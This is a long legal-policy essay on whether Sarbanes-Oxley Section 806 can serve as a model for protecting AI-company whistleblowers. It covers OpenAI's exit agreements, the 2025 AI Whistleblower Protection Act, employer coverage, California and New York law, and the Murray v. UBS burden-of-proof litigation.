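# Sarbanes-Oxley Section 806 as a Model for Protecting AI Whistleblowers

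## How an anti-fraud law became a model for AI employees

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (18 U.S.C. § 1514A), a US federal law passed in 2002, forbids publicly traded companies to retaliate against employees for reporting fraud. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, threats, harassment and anything else an employer does to punish a worker for speaking up. The section doesn't mention artificial intelligence, but people who want a law for AI workers have used it as a model since 2024, when OpenAI staff complained that they could not safely warn anyone about the systems they were building. The main result so far is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act ("the 2025 bill"), which members of both parties introduced in May 2025 but Congress has not passed.

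### Enron and the 2002 law

Enron, a Texas energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debt for years in off-the-books partnerships. That August, one of its vice presidents, Sherron Watkins, had warned the chairman in writing that the company might collapse in accounting scandals. Within days, a lawyer at an outside firm advised Enron on what might follow if it dismissed her, and noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers.

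The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted that advice in its 2002 report and blamed a "corporate code of silence" for letting the fraud continue. It also objected that Enron sold shares nationwide, while the protection of an employee who reported fraud depended on the state where the employee worked. Federal civil servants had a whistleblower law, and airline workers had had one since 2000, but corporate accountants had no equivalent. Senators Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote the provision that became Section 806. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted to accounting fraud, and Congress passed the whole act the following month, with no dissenting votes in the Senate.

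Section 806 protects workers, usually employees of public companies, who make a protected disclosure, meaning a report whose subject and recipient bring it within the law. The report must concern one of several kinds of fraud or a breach of securities rules, and it must go to a federal agency, Congress, or someone inside the company with authority over the worker or the power to investigate. Under the rule of reasonable belief, a worker who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was sincere and a similar person could have held it. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates. OSHA follows the AIR21 procedure, a set of complaint rules and burdens of proof that Congress borrowed from an aviation law passed in 2000. The worker must show that the disclosure was a contributing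 factor, meaning that it helped cause the punishment even if other reasons did too. The employer then avoids liability only if it proves by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. A merit finding is a conclusion by OSHA that there is reasonable cause to believe retaliation occurred. If the department has issued no final decision within 180 days, the worker may take the case to federal court, a right known as the kick-out. A worker who wins gets the job back, lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs.

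### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity. Because the company is private, employees cannot sell this equity on a stock exchange and must wait for the company to arrange a sale, known as a tender offer. In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused stood to lose vested equity, which is pay already earned.

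Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, risking nearly $2 million according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press reports, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been there. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticize the company.

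Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, conclude that publicity rescued Kokotajlo and that the law offered him little. They are right at least about Section 806, because his employer was not a public company and his fears about advanced AI were not a report of fraud. The timing would also have been a problem under any anti-retaliation law. OpenAI was attaching a financial penalty to future speech, whereas Section 806 mostly compensates people for what happened after they spoke.

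### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their own systems but have only weak obligations to share it. Without effective government oversight, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements hindered them, and the signers considered ordinary whistleblower protection insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

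They made four requests of the companies. The first was not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or withhold earned pay to punish such criticism. The second was to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise. The third was to support open criticism by current and former staff, as long as the critics protect trade secrets. The fourth was not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed. The signers accepted that, once an adequate anonymous channel exists, employees should try it before going public.

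In its reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was needed and pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and a safety committee of its board, but it did not commit to the four requests. Even a full commitment would have left employees relying on the company's word, and its chief executive had just disowned terms in the company's own exit agreements.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

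The next move used a different law. In July 2024 it emerged that whistleblowers had complained in a letter to Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial markets regulator, about OpenAI's secrecy agreements. Grassley's office had obtained the letter. Luskin lists the allegations in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*: the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required workers to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, required them to keep violations confidential, and made them give up government whistleblower rewards. In August Grassley wrote to Altman asking for the agreements then in use and for evidence of what had changed. OpenAI has since said that it corrected the agreements.

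The complaint belongs under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, and a drafter should keep it separate from Section 806. SEC Rule 21F-17, issued under Dodd-Frank, prohibits imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the commission, even if no employee has suffered retaliation or sued. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. But the rule protects AI workers only when they communicate with the SEC about possible violations of securities law, and a dangerous experiment at a laboratory doesn't necessarily violate securities law.

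### From company promises to a statute

Over the following year, lawyers and legislators proposed a statute, for which Section 806 provided both mechanisms to copy and a warning about scope.

Section 806 was an attractive model because it already had a process for taking private-sector employees' complaints to the Labor Department and then to court, and judges had spent two decades interpreting its terms. A new law for one industry would also fit Congress's usual approach. Luskin lists earlier whistleblower laws for nuclear energy (1978), federal employees (1989), airlines (2000) and Wall Street (2010). Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) used Sarbanes-Oxley, the law for federal employees and state laws as precedents when they suggested amendments to the 2025 bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

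The trouble with Section 806 was its narrow coverage. An OpenAI engineer who warned in 2024 that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon would not have been covered, because the company was private and the danger was not fraud. An engineer who gave the same warning at Google DeepMind would have worked for a subsidiary of a public company, Alphabet, but would still not have been reporting fraud. A whistleblower can sometimes get around this by finding a securities violation in the same facts. If a company has misled investors about the safety of its product, reporting that may count, and Luskin points to Dodd-Frank as a possible route in such cases. But the engineer would then be protected for reporting the false statement, not for warning about the weapon.

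The 2025 bill kept Section 806's procedure but changed which warnings are protected. It took its threshold from the law for federal employees, which protects warnings of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a rule. LawAI, a think tank of lawyers who work on AI policy, reviewed the bill a few weeks after publishing advice on drafting such a law, and found that the bill met almost all of it. LawAI considered the coverage of dangers the most important feature because it filled a significant gap in existing law.

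A statute of this kind meets only some of the 13 signers' requests. The bill comes close to meeting the first, because an employment contract cannot waive its protections. It does not provide the anonymous channel they asked for. The closest equivalent in Sarbanes-Oxley is a separate provision, Section 301, which requires the audit committees of listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. The bill also does not address the request on going public, since it protects only reports to federal authorities, to Congress and inside the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises AI employees, proposes to cover public disclosure where other reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious (AIWI, 2026).

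### The 2025 bill and its supporters

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the Senate on May 15, 2025. He had helped write Section 806 twenty-three years earlier and now chaired the Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, cosponsored it. In the House, California Republican Jay Obernolte and California Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored the companion bill, H.R. 3460.

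*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an announcement from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, lists six endorsing groups. Some have long worked on whistleblower law, such as the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project. Others, such as Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), work on AI policy. Coons argued that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators or the public do. Jacklyn DeMar, president of The Anti-Fraud Coalition, spoke of protecting safety and also investors, whom Section 806 was already meant to protect. Twenty-two groups later wrote in support of the bill to Bill Cassidy, chairman of the committee that holds it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

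Supporters also argue that a lightly regulated industry needs whistleblowers more than other industries do, because officials have few other ways to learn what goes on inside it. Luskin notes that about 70% of the money the Justice Department recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion, came from cases that began with whistleblowers' tips. This is good evidence that insiders know things investigators do not, but weaker evidence for the 2025 bill, which offers no reward, because those cases arose largely under a law that pays whistleblowers a share of the money recovered.

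Open opponents of the bill are hard to find, but it has stalled. In June 2026, thirteen months after the bill was introduced, the tracking site Legisletter's *S. 1792* page still showed it in committee. It had six cosponsors, up from five at introduction, and only one of them sat on the 23-member committee.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

With the bill stuck, its supporters looked for a larger one to attach it to. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a broad package that would also have barred certain state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft incorporated provisions from several existing bipartisan bills, including whistleblower protections, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026),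 a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from some groups in industry, civil society and the unions, but they objected to the package as a whole.

In July a shorter bill followed, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described as drawn from the larger draft. The new bill left out the whistleblower clauses. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, called them the best-thought-out part of the earlier draft, with rights that covered the whole industry and never expired, and found "not one word" of them in the FRONTIER Act. The act would create a confidential channel for any member of the public to report AI incidents, but it would not protect employees from being fired for using it.

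Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two more frontier AI bills appeared in early December: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. It is uncertain whether any of the three protects whistleblowers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares their regulators, model tests and powers to block a release, but does not mention whistleblowers. Neither does the November announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which covers safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency. Both are summaries and may omit provisions, so a drafter should search the three texts before assuming a gap.

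A letter sent to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, which ARI (2026) published with a long list of other groups, also suggests where whistleblower protection ranks as a priority. The signers cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, but they placed whistleblower protection among the measures that deserve attention, outside the minimum they expected of a federal law. ARI and Encode AI, two of the 2025 bill's first endorsers, both signed.

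In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections in Senate amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the law that sets military policy. Congress passes a new version every year, and Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, though a vote was not guaranteed. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In early December the final text was still unsettled, and there was no confirmation that it would include the amendment. Any bill, including the 2025 bill, lapses if it has not passed by the time the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

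## Deciding who is protected and what they may report

Section 806 protects a worker only when the employer, the subject of the report and the person who receives it all meet the statute's requirements. AI employees have had trouble with all three, although the employer requirement has become easier to meet now that more developers have gone public.

### Covered employers

Section 806, as it now stands in the U.S. Code, mainly covers two kinds of company. The first has registered a class of securities under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which companies listed on a US stock exchange must do. The second must file regular reports under section 15(d) of the same act, usually because it has sold securities to the public without listing them.

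The Labor Department and the courts have read these conditions strictly. *2009 Midwinter Meeting Report* (Lechner, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2009), a survey for the American Bar Association, describes a pasta company that had no registered securities but filed the reports because a contract required it to. In 2004 the department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in these cases, rejected a claim by one of the company's employees because the securities laws did not require the company to file. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2014) lists similar defeats for people who worked for charities, a school district and the American Medical Association.

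By these tests, Anthropic became a covered employer in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that the SEC had declared its registration statement effective on November 18 and that it expected its shares to start trading on Nasdaq the next day. No court has ruled on its coverage, but the statute leaves little doubt. Lechner and colleagues list effective registration "at relevant time" among the conditions of coverage, so an employee dismissed in October would probably have no claim.

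Section 806 does not yet cover OpenAI's staff. The company filed confidential paperwork for a share offering in June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), but a confidential draft does not register any securities. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

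Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been public for years. SpaceX went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Section 806 would extend to the AI developer xAI if SpaceX includes xAI in its consolidated accounts.

### Subsidiaries and contractors

That last condition dates from 2010. The original text did not mention subsidiaries, and many early complaints failed because the worker's employer was a private company owned by a public one. Workers argued in response that the subsidiary had acted as the parent's agent, or that the two were one enterprise. In one case in the Department of Labor digest, the employer was four levels below its listed parent. OSHA and then a judge ruled against the workers, but in 2008 the review board sent the case back so that they could try to prove agency.

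Leahy and Grassley protested that the department was reading their provision too narrowly. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress added any subsidiary or affiliate whose finances appear in the parent's consolidated statements. Most courts treated this as a clarification and applied it to older cases too, according to the *2019 Midwinter Meeting Report* (Brigham, Coveney and colleagues, 2019). The amendment puts Google DeepMind within Section 806, at least for its US staff. Courts have generally refused to apply the section to people employed abroad, which is a serious limit for a laboratory headquartered in London.

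Section 806 forbids a public company's "contractor" or "subcontractor" to retaliate against "an employee", and for years it was unclear whether that included the contractor's own employees or only the public company's. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. Lawson said that her employer forced her out after she questioned accounting that overstated the funds' costs, and Zang said that his employer fired him for pointing out errors in a draft SEC filing. The funds are legally public companies but have no staff, so a law that covered only public companies' own employees would protect nobody who worked on the funds.

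In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a public company's contractor may not retaliate against its own employees. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned for the majority that the forbidden acts (dismissal, demotion, suspension) are things employers do to their own workers, and that Congress had been concerned about Enron's outside accountants and lawyers as well as its staff. The dissenters worried that babysitters and gardeners would sue. Ginsburg thought this unlikely and mentioned possible limits, such as requiring that the report concern the contractor's work for the public company, but left them for later cases.

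Lower courts have since limited *Lawson*. Brigham and colleagues describe a marketing employee who complained that his firm was overbilling a public company. He lost because the overbilling had little effect on the client's shareholders. An accountant who reported false entries in clients' tax documents also lost, because her complaint was unrelated to her firm's work for public companies. OpenAI supplies models to Microsoft, so an OpenAI employee might use *Lawson* to claim protection for reporting a fraud on Microsoft's shareholders, but would not be protected for a complaint about OpenAI's own affairs.

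### Reportable wrongdoing and permitted recipients

A report under Section 806 must concern mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Baker v. Smith & Wesson* (2022) that no other subject qualifies. But some of these categories are broad. Wire fraud includes almost any scheme to get money through false statements sent electronically, and another appeals court held in *Lockheed Martin v. Administrative Review Board* (2013) that an employee of a public company who reports wire fraud need not show harm to shareholders.

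The reasonable belief standard has also become easier for workers to meet. Early decisions required a report to relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the listed violations. The review board abandoned that test in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), and several appeals courts followed. The worker need not name a statute or prove every element of fraud, and judges ask what a person with the same training and experience could have believed. However, the worker must actually have believed that a listed violation was taking place, so an engineer who was thinking only about danger does not meet the standard, even if the fear was reasonable.

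One strength of Section 806 over Dodd-Frank is that it protects reports to a supervisor as well as reports to the government. Dodd-Frank also bans retaliation, and its terms are better for workers, who can go directly to federal court, have longer to sue and can recover double back pay. Paul Somers sued under Dodd-Frank after Digital Realty Trust dismissed him. He had reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC.

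The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers in 2018 because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) notes that another clause of the act protects disclosures covered by Sarbanes-Oxley, which include internal ones. Somers relied on that clause, but the Court applied the definition. Section 806 would have covered his reports, but he had missed its 180-day deadline, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank*. About 80% of SEC whistleblower award recipients in 2016 had first reported internally, so a law that omits internal reports leaves most whistleblowers unprotected when their employer first hears of the problem.

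### A dangerous test result

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that shows how these rules would apply to an AI developer. A routine safety test finds that a new model, with a little manipulation, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, otherwise ignores the result, and misrepresents the test in public.

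If an employee of a listed developer warns a manager in writing that the model is dangerous and the safeguards don't work, Section 806 does not protect the warning. If the employee writes instead that the company told investors the model had passed a test it had failed, the report is probably protected, as long as the employee believed this was fraud and the false statement would matter to an investor. A report that the company lied about the test to win a paying customer could also be protected, as a report of wire fraud.

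A worker's protection depends largely on what the company said. Courts usually dismiss general assurances, such as a claim to take safety seriously, as too vague to mislead anyone, so a worker who reports one as fraud may not meet the reasonable belief requirement. If the company has said nothing about a safety test, the worker usually needs to point to some duty to disclose it. Employees may therefore have less protection when a company quietly ignores a dangerous test result than when it lies about one.

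At OpenAI, the same employee could not use Section 806. Dodd-Frank does cover private companies, which can also defraud the people who buy their shares, but under the *Digital Realty* ruling, the employee would have to report to the SEC before the company retaliated. A memo to a manager would not be enough. Bullock and Arnold, writing before California passed its AI safety law, doubted that a worker who reported the test to the government and lost their job would have any legal recourse.

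### The 2025 bill's definitions

The bill before the U.S. Senate would remove the first obstacle almost completely. It defines an "employer" as anyone in commerce who pays a person for work, which includes private companies, small companies and organizations that do not develop AI, such as a hospital that uses a diagnostic model. A "covered individual" is a current or former employee or independent contractor.

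These people may report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The part about federal law is very broad, since it covers breaches that don't involve safety as long as they are "related to or committed during" the work on AI.

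The bill's definition of AI is also broad, but it excludes a "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor. Employers might argue that this exclusion covers office software with a powerful built-in assistant. The argument is weak because another part of the definition covers machine learning techniques in general, but a drafter could rule it out in one sentence.

The bill protects reports to recipients similar to those in Section 806, with two useful changes. Inside the company, the worker need only reasonably believe that the recipient has authority to act, whereas Section 806 requires the recipient to actually have it. The bill also omits "Federal" from Section 806's phrase "a Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency," so a court could read it to include state agencies.

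In the hypothetical, the employee could now report the ignored test result itself to a manager or the government without having to identify fraud in it.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The bill's most disputed words protect reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. The federal employee law that supplied the rest of the phrase protects disclosure of the danger alone. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the added words. They argue that the words make the worker establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, that no comparable statute does this, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

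They overstate the first point. The bill protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is a violation, so the worker would have to show reasonable grounds for thinking the response inadequate, but not prove that it was. The wording does create a timing problem, however. An employee who discovers a danger on Monday and tells a manager on Tuesday does so before the company has had a chance to respond. Read literally, the bill might not protect that first report, even though it is the one a company should most want.

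The phrase has some merit, because any advanced model carries some risk and Congress may prefer to protect reports of corporate failings over reports of risks that a company is already managing well. But the rest of the threshold already excludes many reports. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a case about a federal employee, an appeals court weighed how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harm.

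Deleting the phrase is the simplest solution. If Congress keeps it, it could adapt a definition from an SEC rule issued under another section of Sarbanes-Oxley. That rule requires lawyers who find evidence of a serious violation at a client to report it higher in the company unless they receive an "appropriate response", which the rule defines by what the lawyer reasonably believes about the response. A similar definition in the 2025 bill would weaken the defense that worries Gitau and colleagues, but the bill would also need to protect the first report explicitly.

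### Outside evaluators, state law and the press

Developers often let independent organizations test their models before release, sometimes without paying them. Gitau and colleagues point out that researchers at these organizations may see a developer report its results selectively, but are neither its employees nor its contractors. The bill would protect such researchers from retaliation by their employer, the evaluation organization, but not by the developer, which could, for example, cut off their access. *Lawson* likewise protects a contractor's workers from the contractor but does not address pressure from the client. The proposed remedy would cover anyone who has access to a nonpublic system under a written agreement, and would ban retaliation by any company with contractual influence over that person's work.

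A second gap is that an employee who reports that a developer has broken California's or New York's AI safety rules may not have reported a violation of federal law. Gitau and colleagues would add state AI laws to the definition of a violation and name state regulators and attorneys general as recipients of reports. They concede that protecting reports about state law in a federal statute raises legal complications, but the law for federal employees already protects reports about "any law". Because Congress has not passed a general AI safety statute, this amendment would probably matter more in practice than most of the others.

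Section 806 does not protect disclosures to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a newspaper about its financial controls. The 2025 bill leaves out press disclosures, so it would not protect them either. Gitau and colleagues object that workers must then either use official channels, even ones that have failed, or lose all protection. Their amendment would protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, and never of classified information.

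The main argument for keeping the limits is that they protect trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand valuable technical secrets to competitors, and they consider the bill's short list of recipients a sensible safeguard. The argument is strong against unrestricted publication of model designs or security flaws. It is weaker against a public statement that a company ignored a failed test, since that need not reveal how the model works, and it hardly applies to confidential reports to a state regulator.

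Drafters should also consider the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. The 2025 bill forbids employers to discriminate against people who report such a danger, but does not expressly extend the immunity to them.

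### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower than the 2025 bill in two ways. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. It also protects warnings of danger only when the danger results from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

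The cyberattacks in the hypothetical, with damage in the tens of millions of dollars, would fall below this threshold unless they also put enough lives at risk. The employee might do better to report a breach of SB 53 itself, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but that also requires a catastrophic risk. Workers outside the safety teams can use California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees in every kind of job but only protects reports of lawbreaking.

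New York's general labor law is closer to the 2025 bill. Section 740 protects current and former employees, and individual contractors, who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. They may report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must usually try to alert the employer before going to a public body. Section 740 does not require any failure to respond to the danger, which is some evidence that a legislature can apply the federal employees' threshold to private companies without the disputed phrase.

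### Contracts that discourage reporting

Since 2010, Section 806 has barred employers from using a contract to waive its protections, or an agreement signed in advance to force disputes over them into private arbitration. The 2025 bill does the same and extends the rule to contractors. Bullock and Arnold consider this one of the bill's key provisions, because every developer could still legally write exit agreements like OpenAI's after OpenAI promised not to enforce its own.

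But a void clause can still deter employees from reporting. An employee might find a dangerous test result while under a contract that forbids disclosing confidential information to any outsider, with no exception for the government. Under the bill, the company could not use that clause to defeat the employee's rights, but the employee would have to know this, trust it and be willing to risk a lawsuit to establish it. An employee who stays silent has made no disclosure and suffered no retaliation, and so has nothing to complain about, which lets the company keep using the contract without penalty.

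SEC Rule 21F-17 applies to the contract itself. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC acted because the wording could discourage people from speaking, although it knew of no employee whom the warning had stopped and no attempt by KBR to enforce it. For someone who has not yet spoken, the rule is more useful than a right to sue later, since it gives companies a reason to remove such clauses before anyone has to test them.

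SB 53 similarly forbids developers to adopt a policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making a protected disclosure. Gitau and colleagues propose a federal version that would ban any agreement a worker could reasonably understand as restricting a report. To reproduce the SEC's results under Rule 21F-17, a law would also need to name an enforcer. The 2025 bill relies on complaints from individuals who have suffered retaliation, and gives no agency the power to act against a contract on its own initiative.

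## Deciding what must be proved and what the worker can recover

Employers rarely admit that they fired someone for speaking up, and they hold most of the records that would show it. A whistleblower law therefore must set how strong the link between the disclosure and the punishment has to be, and who has to prove it.

### The two-step test

Under the AIR21 burdens of proof, the worker must show that, more likely than not, the employer knew of her disclosure and the disclosure was a contributing factor in the punishment. To defend itself, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Courts often explain this standard as "highly probable".

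Congress first wrote this test for federal employees, in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Until then, courts had required employees to prove that the disclosure was a "significant", "motivating", "substantial" or "predominant" factor, according to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Anand, Karlan and colleagues, 2025), a Supreme Court filing on behalf of a dismissed bank employee. Congress replaced these adjectives with "contributing" and copied the test into the aviation law in 2000.

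Suppose an AI developer lays off 8% of its staff, including a safety evaluator who warned her director three weeks earlier that a new model had failed a test. The director helped choose who would be laid off. The company shows that it needed to save money and had more evaluators than it could use. She produces a message, sent after the warning, in which the director called her "not a team player". The jurors conclude that the warning counted against her, but they think there is a 60% chance that she would have lost her job anyway.

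She wins under the AIR21 test because the warning played a part, and a 60% chance that she would have lost her job anyway is well short of highly probable. If she had to prove that the warning was the decisive cause, she would lose, because the jurors see only a 40% chance that she would have kept her job without it.

The choice of test matters less when the evidence clearly favors one side. She would lose under either test if the company had settled the list of people to dismiss before she gave the warning, and she would win under either if it had dismissed nobody else and could give no reason for dismissing her. But general layoffs often produce close cases, because the company has a real reason to dismiss somebody and may have kept little record of why it chose a particular worker.

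Employers can fairly object that the test sometimes compensates people who would probably have lost their jobs anyway, as in this example. The justification is that the employer made the decision and is better placed to document it, so it should bear the risk when the evidence is unclear.

### Murray v. UBS

The leading case on these burdens also involved a layoff. UBS, a Swiss bank, hired Trevor Murray in 2011 to write research on bonds backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports were independent. Murray's lawyers, Anand and colleagues, say the head of the trading desk told him to clear his articles with the traders and complained that one was "too bearish". Murray reported this pressure to his supervisor, Michael Schumacher, in December 2011 and January 2012. Schumacher, who had recently given him a strong review, suggested that UBS either dismiss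 him or move him to the trading desk, where he would no longer have to certify anything. The desk would not take him, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012.

UBS's lawyers give a different account in *Brief in Opposition* (Scalia, Hungar and colleagues, 2025). The bank had lost $2 billion on a London trading desk and was cutting staff. An executive who had to eliminate seven positions in Murray's group decided the group could do without a mortgage-bond strategist. The lawyers say that Schumacher opposed the cut and that the proposed transfer was an attempt to save Murray's job.

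Murray complained to the Labor Department in August 2012, waited the required 180 days without a decision, and sued in federal court. He won before a jury in 2017, according to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al* (2026), and the award was $903,300. He had asked for $3 million and was supporting himself with an hourly grocery store job at the time of the trial, Larson reported in *UBS Whistle-Blower Retaliation Win Overturned on Appeal*.

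In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set the verdict aside because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". All nine justices disagreed in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (US Supreme Court, 2024). Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that the two-step test is how the law addresses intent, so a worker does not also have to prove hostility. *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent* (Employment Law Worldview) explains that it would not matter if UBS had let Murray go because it thought he would be happier in a job without certification duties. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but wrote separately that the worker must still show an intentional choice in which the disclosure played some role.

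### The disputed jury instruction

The Supreme Court did not decide UBS's second objection, which was to the trial judge's definition of a contributing factor. The judge had told the jury that it meant one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. In February 2025 the Second Circuit set the verdict aside again, by two votes to one, because of those words.

Judge Park, writing for the majority in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (Second Circuit, 2025), found two faults in the phrase. "Tended to" could lead jurors to ask whether whistleblowing generally gets people fired rather than whether it got Murray fired. "Affect in any way" could cover an effect on how the dismissal happened, such as a decision to consult a lawyer first, even if the disclosure did not help cause the dismissal. Scalia and colleagues add that a personnel manager had testified that UBS would probably delay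 a dismissal while it investigated a complaint. The jury could therefore have held the bank liable because Murray's complaint kept him in his job longer.

Judge Myrna Pérez dissented, pointing out that neither side had argued at trial that a general tendency, or an effect on the manner of the dismissal, would be enough. The jurors had also sent the trial judge a note asking who counted as "UBS", and whether someone could contribute passively by not fighting for Murray. She took this to show that they were considering the actual decision to fire him. She also quoted opinions by both judges in the majority that use "tended to" to describe an effect in a particular case.

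Pérez is more convincing about what this jury understood. But the majority has a point about the jury instruction's wording, since "helped bring about" is clearer and no harder to prove. According to Scalia and colleagues, one of Murray's own lawyers told the trial judge that the instruction's phrase was "an improper statement of the law".

The legal definition matters beyond this case. Anand and colleagues count eight other appeals courts that define a contributing factor under AIR21 in the words the Second Circuit rejected, and two that do so under similar laws. The Labor Department also uses this wording, which comes from a statement that accompanied the 1989 law. UBS's lawyers reply that almost none of those courts was reviewing a jury instruction, and that their decisions came before the Supreme Court described a contributing factor as one with "a share in bringing about" the result.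 But Murray's lawyers point out in *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (Anand, Karlan and colleagues, 2025) that the Fourth and Ninth Circuits repeated the older definition in 2025, after that ruling.

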